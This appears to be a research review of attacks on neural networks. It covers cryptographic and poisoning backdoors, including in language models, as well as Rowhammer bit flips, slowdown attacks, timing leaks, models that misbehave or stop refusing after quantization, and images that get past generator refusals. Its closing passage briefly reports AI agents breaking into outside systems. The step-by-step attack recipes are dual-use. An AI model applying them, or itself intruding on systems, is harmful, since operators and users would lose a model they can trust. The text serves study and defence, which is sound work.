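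This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was limited. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet "partly support the finding", and another called the analysis of its causes too preliminary.

Gao, Wu and colleagues tested many combinations of training and attack in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*. They found that whether adversarial training helps depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. For example, training on spatial adversarial examples, which distort the geometry of an image, gave notable protection against small-patch triggers. A developer therefore has to guess what kind of trigger the attacker will use.

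Weng and colleagues recommend that designers of defences consider both attacks, to avoid a false sense of security. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does this by reporting each defence's accuracy on clean images, its accuracy on adversarial examples and the success rate of the backdoor. Without the backdoor success rate, a paper could present a network as an improvement even though it is easier to backdoor.

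### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer may be able to plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist under certain assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory.

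One construction hides the backdoor from a bank that can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify with a public key. The company adds a check that reads one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To find an application that sets off the check, the bank would have to forge a signature. This construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who inspects the classifier's parameters might find the check.

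The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks. One example has a single hidden layer of cosines:

output = the sign of w₁ · cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m · cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

An honest trainer draws the lists of numbers g₁ to g_m at random and adjusts only the weights w₁ to w_m. The dishonest trainer draws each g so that, for one secret list k, the product g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. A sum of 2.1 becomes about −2.1, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

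Telling these g from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume this problem is hard, which follows if certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Their similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

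The cosine result holds whatever method the trainer uses to fit the weights w, including methods designed to make the classifier robust. If an honest trainer could produce a classifier with no adversarial examples, a dishonest one might produce a classifier that looked identical but had an adversarial example next to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

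The argument does not undermine the certificates from smoothing or bound propagation, however, because those are proofs about a particular classifier. The argument also works in reverse. Suppose an efficient procedure could certify honestly trained classifiers against input changes of a given size. It would fail to certify a classifier whose backdoor used changes of that size, and the failure would reveal the backdoor. An undetectable backdoor using changes of that size therefore could not exist for that training method.

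The cosine network's backdoor has other limits. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the backdoor would survive further training. They did show that a trainer can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent no longer changes it, and signature-based backdoors can use this method.

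They also suggest countermeasures that do not require finding the backdoor. Since the cosine construction depends on the company choosing its random numbers dishonestly, the bank could supply the numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. This helps only if the bank knows exactly how the company should train the classifier. The bank could also add noise to each input and average the classifier's outputs, as in randomized smoothing. That works if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, but a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

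### Backdoors planted through labels

These constructions assume an attacker who controls the training process. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot get the same protection by poisoning labels alone. Suppose an attacker uses labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker also cannot teach the model a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

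Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1024. The attacker and the defender both scored about 50% on this rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

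The defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples, because an attacker who rarely uses the trigger leaves few to collect. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model and used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. The rule required several secret strings to appear together. The defender could reconstruct the rule with 95% accuracy from at most 10,000 examples when it used up to eight strings, but most attempts failed when it used ten.

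The proof also leaves out poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised using the secret rule, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way. Attackers who can write the parameters directly have more options. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. In 2025, Christiano and colleagues proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are impossible to defend against efficiently if the attacker can choose the model's function freely. For defenders who cannot collect any triggers, Kaneko cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing a backdoor without first detecting it.

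## Attacks through hardware, number formats and running time

Hong criticises researchers for studying neural networks in isolation from the machines that run them. Hong bases this criticism on three studies, which cover memory faults, running time and the secrecy of a network's design. Research on memory faults has since moved from simulations to attacks on real graphics processors.

### A single flipped bit

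Hong's networks stored each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, a form of scientific notation in base two. One bit records the sign, eight record the exponent, and 23 record the mantissa, which holds the digits after the leading 1:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, take a parameter of 0.15625 as an example. It equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. If the first 0 becomes a 1, the stored exponent is 11111100, or 252, and the parameter becomes

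1.25 × 2^(252 − 127) = 1.25 × 2¹²⁵ ≈ 5.3 × 10³⁷

Flipping the largest bit of the mantissa would only change 0.15625 to 0.21875. A parameter of 10³⁷ makes its neuron's output so large that it outweighs everything else in the following layers.

Earlier research had suggested that networks tolerate memory errors well. Qin and colleagues had randomly corrupted 2,600 of the 2.5 million parameters of a CIFAR-10 network, and it lost no more than 5% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues looked for the single bit flip that did the most damage. They tested 19 image classifiers. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. This would have taken about 942 days for one of the large ImageNet networks, so for those networks they sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the top exponent bit.

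A parameter counted as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy, for example from 80% to below 72%. In most of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. All 19 networks had at least one parameter in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the accuracy.

The proportion is close to half because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A huge positive parameter usually produces a huge positive output, which ReLU leaves unchanged, while a huge negative one usually produces a negative output, which ReLU removes. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative numbers through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable.

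The attacker's choice of bit cannot fully explain the contrast with Qin and colleagues' result. Hong and colleagues found that 47% of the parameters were vulnerable in a CIFAR-10 network of the same size. A random flip would therefore have at least a 1.5% chance of doing serious damage, and 2,600 random flips would include about 38 damaging ones. Qin and colleagues probably stored or corrupted the parameters in a less harmful way, so the number format seems to matter too.

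### Rowhammer

To use this weakness, an attacker must change memory that belongs to another program. Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory recharges every cell many times a second. Reading one row of cells over and over makes neighbouring rows leak faster, and some cells flip before the next recharge. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer. The attacker's program only has to read its own data, but it must run on the same machine as the victim's program, which can happen when cloud customers share a machine.

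Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer using a database of flips recorded from 12 memory setups, rather than attacking a running network. An attacker who could choose which parameter to hit needed a median of 64 attempts. They reported that even an attacker with no control over where the flips landed could cut a network's accuracy by over 10% within a minute.

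### What low precision protects

Developers often convert the parameters of a trained network to a format with fewer bits, which is called quantization. An 8-bit format typically stores each parameter as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a fixed scale to give the parameter's value. If the scale is 0.01, flipping one bit changes a parameter by at most 1.28. In Hong and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, low-precision formats reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from about 50% to between 1% and 2%.

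*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection is incomplete. Quantized networks still keep a few numbers in a larger format to preserve accuracy. Image classifiers, for example, often store their biases as 32-bit integers. With a scale of 0.0001, flipping the second-highest bit of such an integer changes the bias by about 107,000.

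In one CIFAR-10 network, a random bit flip in these larger numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in the 8-bit numbers had a median effect of zero. The 8-bit numbers account for up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image classifiers, so tests with random flips mostly hit them and understate the damage an attacker can do by targeting the remaining bits.

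Earlier attacks searched for particular bits to flip, which required the exact parameters and some test data. Abumandour and colleagues' attack can use a flip anywhere in the larger numbers, so the attacker needs to know only the network's design. They tested it on six image classifiers and four language models. On a real server whose memory had a standard protection against Rowhammer, it brought the median accuracy of all ten to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. The attack kept working while the victim retrained the image classifiers, because retraining changes the parameters but not their formats.

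*SBFA* (2025) describes a search that reduced several language models to near-zero accuracy by flipping one bit, and that found critical bits in many layers and kinds of parameter. Although this seems to disagree with the previous result about where the dangerous bits are, the two are compatible, because a search can find rare dangerous bits among numbers that are usually harmless to change.

An attacker may not need access to the exact model. Developers often build new models on public ones. Hong and colleagues found that all the vulnerable parameters in copied, frozen layers stayed vulnerable in the new network. The same problem affects models that answer questions about pictures, which often contain a public language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flipping bits chosen using only the language model also removed at least half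 the accuracy of the picture-answering models built on it.

### Graphics processors

Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate GPU, an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. They found only eight flips in the memory they tested, but a few were enough for an attack. They used four of them against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit parameters, making 50 attempts per network and reporting the worst result.

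Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit, which in this format multiplies a small parameter by 65,536 and would turn 0.15625 into 10,240. Either flip cut a network's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two were in the mantissa and had almost no effect. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory, but other access patterns might still work on those cards.

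The recommended defence was error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair any single flip in a small block. On the A6000 it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. It stopped the early GPU attacks, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced about 7,000 times as many flips on the same type of card. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than the error correction can repair.

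With error correction switched on, this attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour and could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports such a takeover on four types of card. However, Lin and colleagues could switch on error correction only on the A6000, because their cloud provider did not offer it on the other three.

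These demonstrations concern crashes and control of the machine rather than accuracy. Changing a chosen parameter without being detected would be harder. In tests with error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double bit flips, which error correction would detect, and only two triple flips, which it could miss. But an attacker with full control of the computer might not need Rowhammer to change a model's parameters.

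### Backdoors from memory faults

A smaller change can leave a network's accuracy intact and still create a backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, describe an attack called OneFlip that does this with one bit and no poisoned data. The attacker needs a copy of the parameters and proceeds in this order:

1. The attacker picks a weight in the last layer that has little effect on ordinary images, for example one of 0.75.
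2. The attacker picks a bit that changes it moderately. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5.
3. The attacker designs a trigger that greatly increases the number this weight multiplies, for example from 0.1 to 10.
4. The attacker flips the bit in the victim's memory and shows the network images with the trigger.

For an ordinary image, the flip raises the weight's contribution to the attacker's class from 0.075 to 0.15, which has little effect, but with the trigger the contribution is 15. On average across four image datasets, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantized networks.

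Those figures assume that only the intended bit flips. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OneFlip on three real memory modules, where Rowhammer also flipped other bits nearby. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.3%.

| Memory module | Share of memory pages with weak cells | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Success of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
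| A | 7.1% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| B | 36.7% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| C | 60.9% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

A developer would probably notice such a loss of accuracy. Roy and colleagues hammered each page long enough to make its flips repeatable, so a gentler attack might have caused fewer stray flips. Their own method records every flip a module produces, then chooses where to place the parameters so that the flips together create the backdoor. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules and kept clean accuracy above 83%, which was still several points below normal.

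Part of that success came from the trigger itself, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, that the attacker had optimised against the clean network. When Roy and colleagues kept a smaller network's parameters away from weak cells, the patch alone still produced the attacker's label for 49% of images, compared with 90% when the flips were included. In OneFlip's example, too, the trigger would contribute 7.5 without any flip. Both attacks therefore combine an adversarial input with a changed model, much like the joint attack of Pang and colleagues.

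Another possible defence is to keep parameters away from weak cells, but on module C this would exclude 61% of the memory. Excluding only the pages with the most flips would leave more memory usable, but nobody has tested that against an attacker who adapts. *BridgeHammer* (2026) extends this kind of backdoor to chips on which the main processor and a built-in GPU share the same memory.

### Making a network slow

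A multi-exit network saves time on easy inputs. It has extra classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its earlier layers. If an exit's confidence reaches a set threshold, such as 0.9, the network gives that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. It might recognise a frog on a plain background at the first exit but use every layer for a frog among leaves.

Hong found that standard adversarial examples do not slow such networks down. A likely reason is that they produce confident mistakes, so the network stops early with the wrong answer. The slowdown attack, DeepSloth, therefore changes the objective and makes every exit unsure:

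minimise L(f₁(x + δ), u) + … + L(f_K(x + δ), u) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f₁ to f_K are the outputs of the K exits, and u gives every class the same probability, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10. L is the cross-entropy between an exit's output and u, so it is smallest when the output equals u. The attacker can minimise this sum with the same gradient steps that PGD uses.

Hong tested four network designs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The attack removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of the early exits when it used a separate perturbation for each image. If half of all images stop after a fifth of the computation and the rest use all of it, the network saves 40% of the computation on average, and a 90% reduction in that benefit would leave a saving of only 4%. A single perturbation for all images, or for all images of one class, removed 5% to 45% of the benefit.

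An attack can increase delay proportionally more than computation when a small device runs the first layers and sends only difficult images to a remote server. If 80% of images take 10 milliseconds on the device and the rest take 110 because they go to the server, the average is 30 milliseconds. Sending every image to the server raises the average to 110 milliseconds, nearly four times as long. In Hong's tests of this arrangement, the attack made the average delay 1.5 to 5 times as long.

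Adversarial training gave little protection against slowdowns. *A Panda?* (2020), which introduced DeepSloth, calls it "not effective", while Hong's dissertation describes its protection as limited. A network can label an altered image correctly and still be too unsure to stop early. Salvatore and colleagues observed that robust networks tend to be less confident when they are right, so adversarial training may even make the problem worse. Hong found a trade-off among saving computation, resisting ordinary adversarial examples and resisting slowdowns.

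Exits can also defend against memory faults. Aegis answers each input from a randomly chosen exit, so a bit flip in a late layer cannot affect answers from earlier exits. Abumandour and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network protected by Aegis and reduced it to guessing in every run. Aegis raised the median number of flips needed only from four to six, because the numbers the attack targets affect nearly every exit.

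Language models are a newer target for slowdown attacks because they generate one token at a time, so longer outputs take more time. In 2025 Kumar and colleagues described OverThink, an attack on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in a document the model will read. The model generates extra tokens working on the puzzle but can still answer the user's question correctly, so checking its answers would not reveal the attack.

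### Learning a network's design from timing

A computation can also leak information while it runs. A processor keeps recently used code and data in a small, fast memory called a cache. In a Flush+Reload attack, the attacker removes a piece of shared library code from the cache, waits, and then measures how long the code takes to load again. If it loads quickly, another program has used it in the meantime.

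Popular libraries such as PyTorch run each kind of layer with its own code, and a network processes its layers in a fixed order. The attacker can therefore observe which operations the victim's network performs, in what order and for how long. Larger layers take longer, so if a layer with 3,072 inputs takes twice as long as a known layer with as many inputs and 100 outputs, it probably has about 200 outputs. The next layer must then accept the same number of inputs, which rules out many other designs.

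Hong's method lists the designs consistent with the observed sequence, then discards those whose layer sizes are incompatible with each other or with the timings. It used the trace of a network processing a single input. Hong tested it on an image classifier whose design came from an expensive automated search and on the data-processing steps of a malware detector, and it reconstructed both without error.

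An attacker who learns only the design still does not know θ, but has gray-box rather than black-box access and can build a closer substitute model for preparing adversarial examples or poisoned data.

By 2026 attackers could also use a stolen design to plan a memory attack. Abumandour and colleagues recover the design of the victim's network by comparing the order and timing of its operations with profiles recorded in advance. The design shows which numbers the network stores in a larger format, which is all they need to choose their targets. Hong had studied timing leaks and bit flips as separate threats, while this attack uses timing leaks to prepare the bit flips. The leak matters less when the developer has already published the design, as is common for open models.

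### Models that change when rounded

A dishonest supplier can also exploit quantization, in which a user rounds a model's parameters to save memory. The supplier can publish a model that behaves well in its original format but misbehaves after rounding. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever w₂ − w₁ is greater than 0.05, with weights w₁ = 0.26 and w₂ = 0.34. The difference is 0.08, so it refuses. If the user rounds both weights to the nearest 0.1, each becomes 0.3, the difference is zero, and the model complies.

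For a whole network, the supplier can work backwards:

1. The supplier trains a model to misbehave and rounds its parameters.
2. For each rounded parameter, the supplier works out the range of values that round to it. For 0.3, this is roughly 0.25 to 0.35.
3. The supplier retrains the unrounded model to behave well and moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the edge.

The third step is projected gradient descent again, applied to the parameters instead of the image. The published model then passes its tests, but rounding it restores the bad model exactly. Hong and three colleagues demonstrated quantization attacks on image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021). Egashira and colleagues used the method above on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), for example to make a model write insecure code only after rounding. In 2025 they extended it to GGUF, a popular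 file format for running language models on personal computers.

Users can protect themselves by testing the rounded model they will run, but only if the tests cover the bad behaviour. A supplier could still add an ordinary backdoor with a secret trigger. Adding a little random noise to the parameters before rounding may also help, because it makes some of them round to different values, but too much noise would damage the model.

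### New threats and new goals

Hong hypothesised that neural networks are especially vulnerable to existing attacks, and later work largely supports this. Rowhammer and Flush+Reload both existed before they were used against neural networks. DeepSloth is a familiar attack on inputs with a different loss, and in rounding attacks a dishonest supplier uses a familiar optimisation method. An attacker who plants a backdoor through a memory fault has the same goal as one who plants it by poisoning data, but needs no access to training.

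Memory faults added a new kind of perturbation budget, counted in flipped bits. Changing a parameter from 0.15625 to 10³⁷ is enormous by the usual measures of distance, but in memory it takes one bit, the same as a change in the eighth decimal place. Mathematically, a flip only replaces θ with a slightly different list of parameters, which could have been studied without hardware. A certificate for f(x; θ) no longer applies once θ has changed. Checking the model file doesn't reveal the change because, as Roy and colleagues point out, the flips exist only in memory and disappear when the model is reloaded.

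Hong's criticism is therefore strongest for memory faults and timing leaks, which depend on how a computer stores and runs the network. It is weaker for slowdowns, because researchers who already had PGD only needed to consider what other goals an attacker might have.

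## How well the assumed attackers match real ones

An attack that works in an experiment may be of little use to a real attacker. In most experiments on adversarial examples, the attacker starts with a correctly classified image and may change it only slightly. Many experiments also give the attacker the network's parameters. Critics argue that researchers chose these conditions for convenience, and that real attackers have different aims, different limits and easier methods.

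### Who needs an invisible change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that someone would have to attack with a change people cannot see. They found no compelling case, although they did find plausible attackers with other limits:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An image that people cannot tell from a given original | No compelling case |
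| Any altered version that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

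Over fifty defence papers assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Some real attackers don't face that limit. For example, someone pirating a boxing match has no reason to hide that the picture is cropped, because viewers don't mind.

In the scenarios that these papers used as motivation, attackers often have easier methods. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount would fail as soon as a bank teller compared the picture with the payment.

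An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier by raising the error rate on unaltered images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of them, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary network.

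Gilmer and colleagues base their argument on having failed to find examples, and they describe their scenarios as rough sketches. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the usual threat model applied to image classifiers in real use.

### Whether attackers compute gradients

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used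 decades-old tricks.

This sample could easily miss the best attacks, because it contains only pages near the decision boundary. If an attacker followed the gradient far enough, the detector would confidently classify the page as legitimate, and the experts would never see it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of emails that had got past every filter at five companies and were then reported by their recipients. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a system that could overcome cloaking, in which a website hides its malicious content from automated visitors. Cloaking requires no gradient, since the detector never receives the content it should judge. But this sample leaves out emails that also fooled the recipients.

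Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the human time an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

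Real systems also make gradients hard to estimate. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. The sender also gets no immediate answer revealing the model's decision. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that the inputs to network intrusion detectors depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. For example, someone who sends more packets usually also sends more bytes.

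None of this proves the claim in the paper's title that real attackers don't compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in the slides for their talk: "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### What access outsiders have

A survey can show which attacks are possible, even if nobody has tried them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems.

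| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can submit inputs and have the model itself (white-box evasion) | 4.1% |
| Outsiders can submit inputs but do not have the model (black-box evasion) | 34.6% |
| Outsiders have no access to the training data | 71.6% |
| The training data is open to the public | 6.6% |
| The company fine-tunes models made by others | 48.1% |

About a quarter of the respondents left at least one of the main access questions blank, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

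Limits on queries were usually either strict or absent. Of the systems, 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.5% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the number that most of the black-box attacks in one review needed. The mismatch that Grosse and colleagues see between research and practice is smaller than this last figure suggests, because systems with no limit also accept 1,000 queries. Adding up the higher categories, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems.

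The mismatch is clearer for poisoning. All 16 poisoning papers in another review altered at least 10% of the training data, but 30.3% of respondents used no public data and another 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. Later research partly addresses this objection. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up far less than 0.01% of the training text.

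An attacker who cannot access a company's training data could still alter some of it at a public source before the company downloads it. Among respondents whose training data outsiders could not access, about 17% had collected more than half of it from public sources.

The survey covers only the access that respondents knew about, so it leaves out intruders and dishonest employees. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey therefore provides little evidence about companies that rely on a large commercial model, which are much more common now than in 2023.

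### What a worst case bounds

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a defence against the strongest attacker also stops weaker ones. This is a good answer to objections about what the attacker knows, as long as both attackers are allowed to make the same changes.

The reply does not answer objections about the changes themselves, because a real attacker can ignore the budget. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They altered only the background around each digit, by any amount, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A simpler attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, needed no access to the parameters and found an error after a median of six queries. The standard threat model therefore assumes an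 attacker with extensive knowledge of the network but strictly limits the changes that attacker can make.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors of that paper, disagrees with part of its argument. A test set of random images also fails to represent real use if attackers are sometimes present. For security, Goodfellow argues, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers appear. Suppose a share p of all images comes from an attacker who always fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Using the accuracies of Mądry and colleagues' network, the two are equally good when

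0.952 · (1 − p) = 0.873 · (1 − p) + 0.458 · p

which gives p ≈ 0.15. The robust network is the better choice only if attackers send more than about 15% of the images, or if the errors they cause are much more costly than ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues show a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%.

Small perturbations can also be worth studying as a simple test problem, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues originally intended them. They hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of change.

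Another reply is that attackers adapt. They use old tricks because those still work, and once defenders block them, a harder method may become worthwhile. Even then, attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, whereas a researcher would use the gradient to choose them. Both are looking for the same kind of adversarial example, so evidence that criminals don't compute gradients does not show that they cannot find one.

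### When people and models see different pictures

New uses for a model can also give attackers a reason to use an old attack. People now ask vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether a news photograph is genuine or which of two products to buy. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who publishes a picture that looks ordinary to people but that the model perceives as something else. The model's answer is faithful to what it perceives but wrong about the actual picture, and readers believe it because they trust the model. Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this.

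The attacker first chooses a target t, which can be an image or a phrase such as "fake news". Several public CLIP models, f₁ to f_k, convert pictures and text into lists of numbers that researchers can compare. The attacker then uses PGD to solve

maximise sim(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + sim(f_k(x + δ), f_k(t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Most of the attacks used 15,000 steps and a budget of 8/255. The search needs no access to the commercial model, because the result transfers to it.

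In one test, Zhang and colleagues made 90 images by altering photographs of ten public figures so that, to the CLIP models, each person resembled each of the other nine in turn. They then asked four models who was in each image.

| Model | Failed to name the right person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
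| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked three image generators to make cartoon versions of ten sexually explicit pictures. The generators refused every original. After the researchers altered the pictures to resemble dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy, and the cartoons were still explicit. Success rates across both tests ranged from 22% to 100%, but the lower rates are for naming a chosen person and the higher ones are for getting past a filter, which are different tasks. The models date from early 2026 or before, so later models may do better or worse.

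An attacker can also try again. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can test pictures privately before they publish one. If each version had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of five would work 71% of the time:

1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71

Versions of the same picture probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

Invisibility matters here because a person looks at the same picture as the model. In one example, the attacker altered a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that models would take it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models tested answered every time that it was safe during pregnancy. That answer would have been correct and harmless for a photograph of the supplement, but it is harmful when the reader sees the acne drug and reads that it is safe. A crude change, like putting a bag over a stop sign,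 would not work here because the reader would see that something was wrong.

This answers Gilmer and colleagues only in part. The reader never sees the original photograph, so the altered one has to look like an ordinary picture of the drug but need not be identical to the original. That is closer to their category of images that do not look suspicious. In the test with explicit pictures, the attacker did not need to hide the change from anyone and only had to preserve the content.

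The attack also has clear limits:

- **It can only change what the model sees.** No picture will make a model with access to current news announce a false death when someone asks who died today. An attacker who also controls the question can get round this. The attacker shows readers a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, makes the model see a photograph of a particular billionaire, and asks "who is it?"
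- **Text gets in the way.** Models read words well, so pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but not if the question directed the model to the text.
- **Long answers can reveal it.** A model that explains its answer may name the object it thinks it sees.
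- **The changes are often faintly visible.** At a budget of 4/255, the models almost never named the person the attacker had chosen. At 8/255, an attentive reader may notice the pattern in a sharp image, although misinformation can spread even if it fools only some readers.

### Incidents and demonstrations

These results are demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues discuss real attackers using such methods only as a future possibility. They reported the results to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and had received no response when they published.

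In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues drew on 23 experts from industry and universities and reported "relatively few documented operational incidents" in AI security. They say attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, and have not yet used attacks optimised against a particular model on a large scale. This is the most recent assessment, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 study for the claim about attackers' preferences, so it adds little new evidence about 2025 and 2026.

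The recent cases that Pustozerova and colleagues name are of other kinds. Several are security flaws in AI assistants, which an attacker might exploit through the data an assistant reads or the tools it uses. In others, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, so the AI caused the harm and was not the target. The word "poisoning" can mislead here, because an agent's data or memory can also be "poisoned" while it is running, without any change to its training data.

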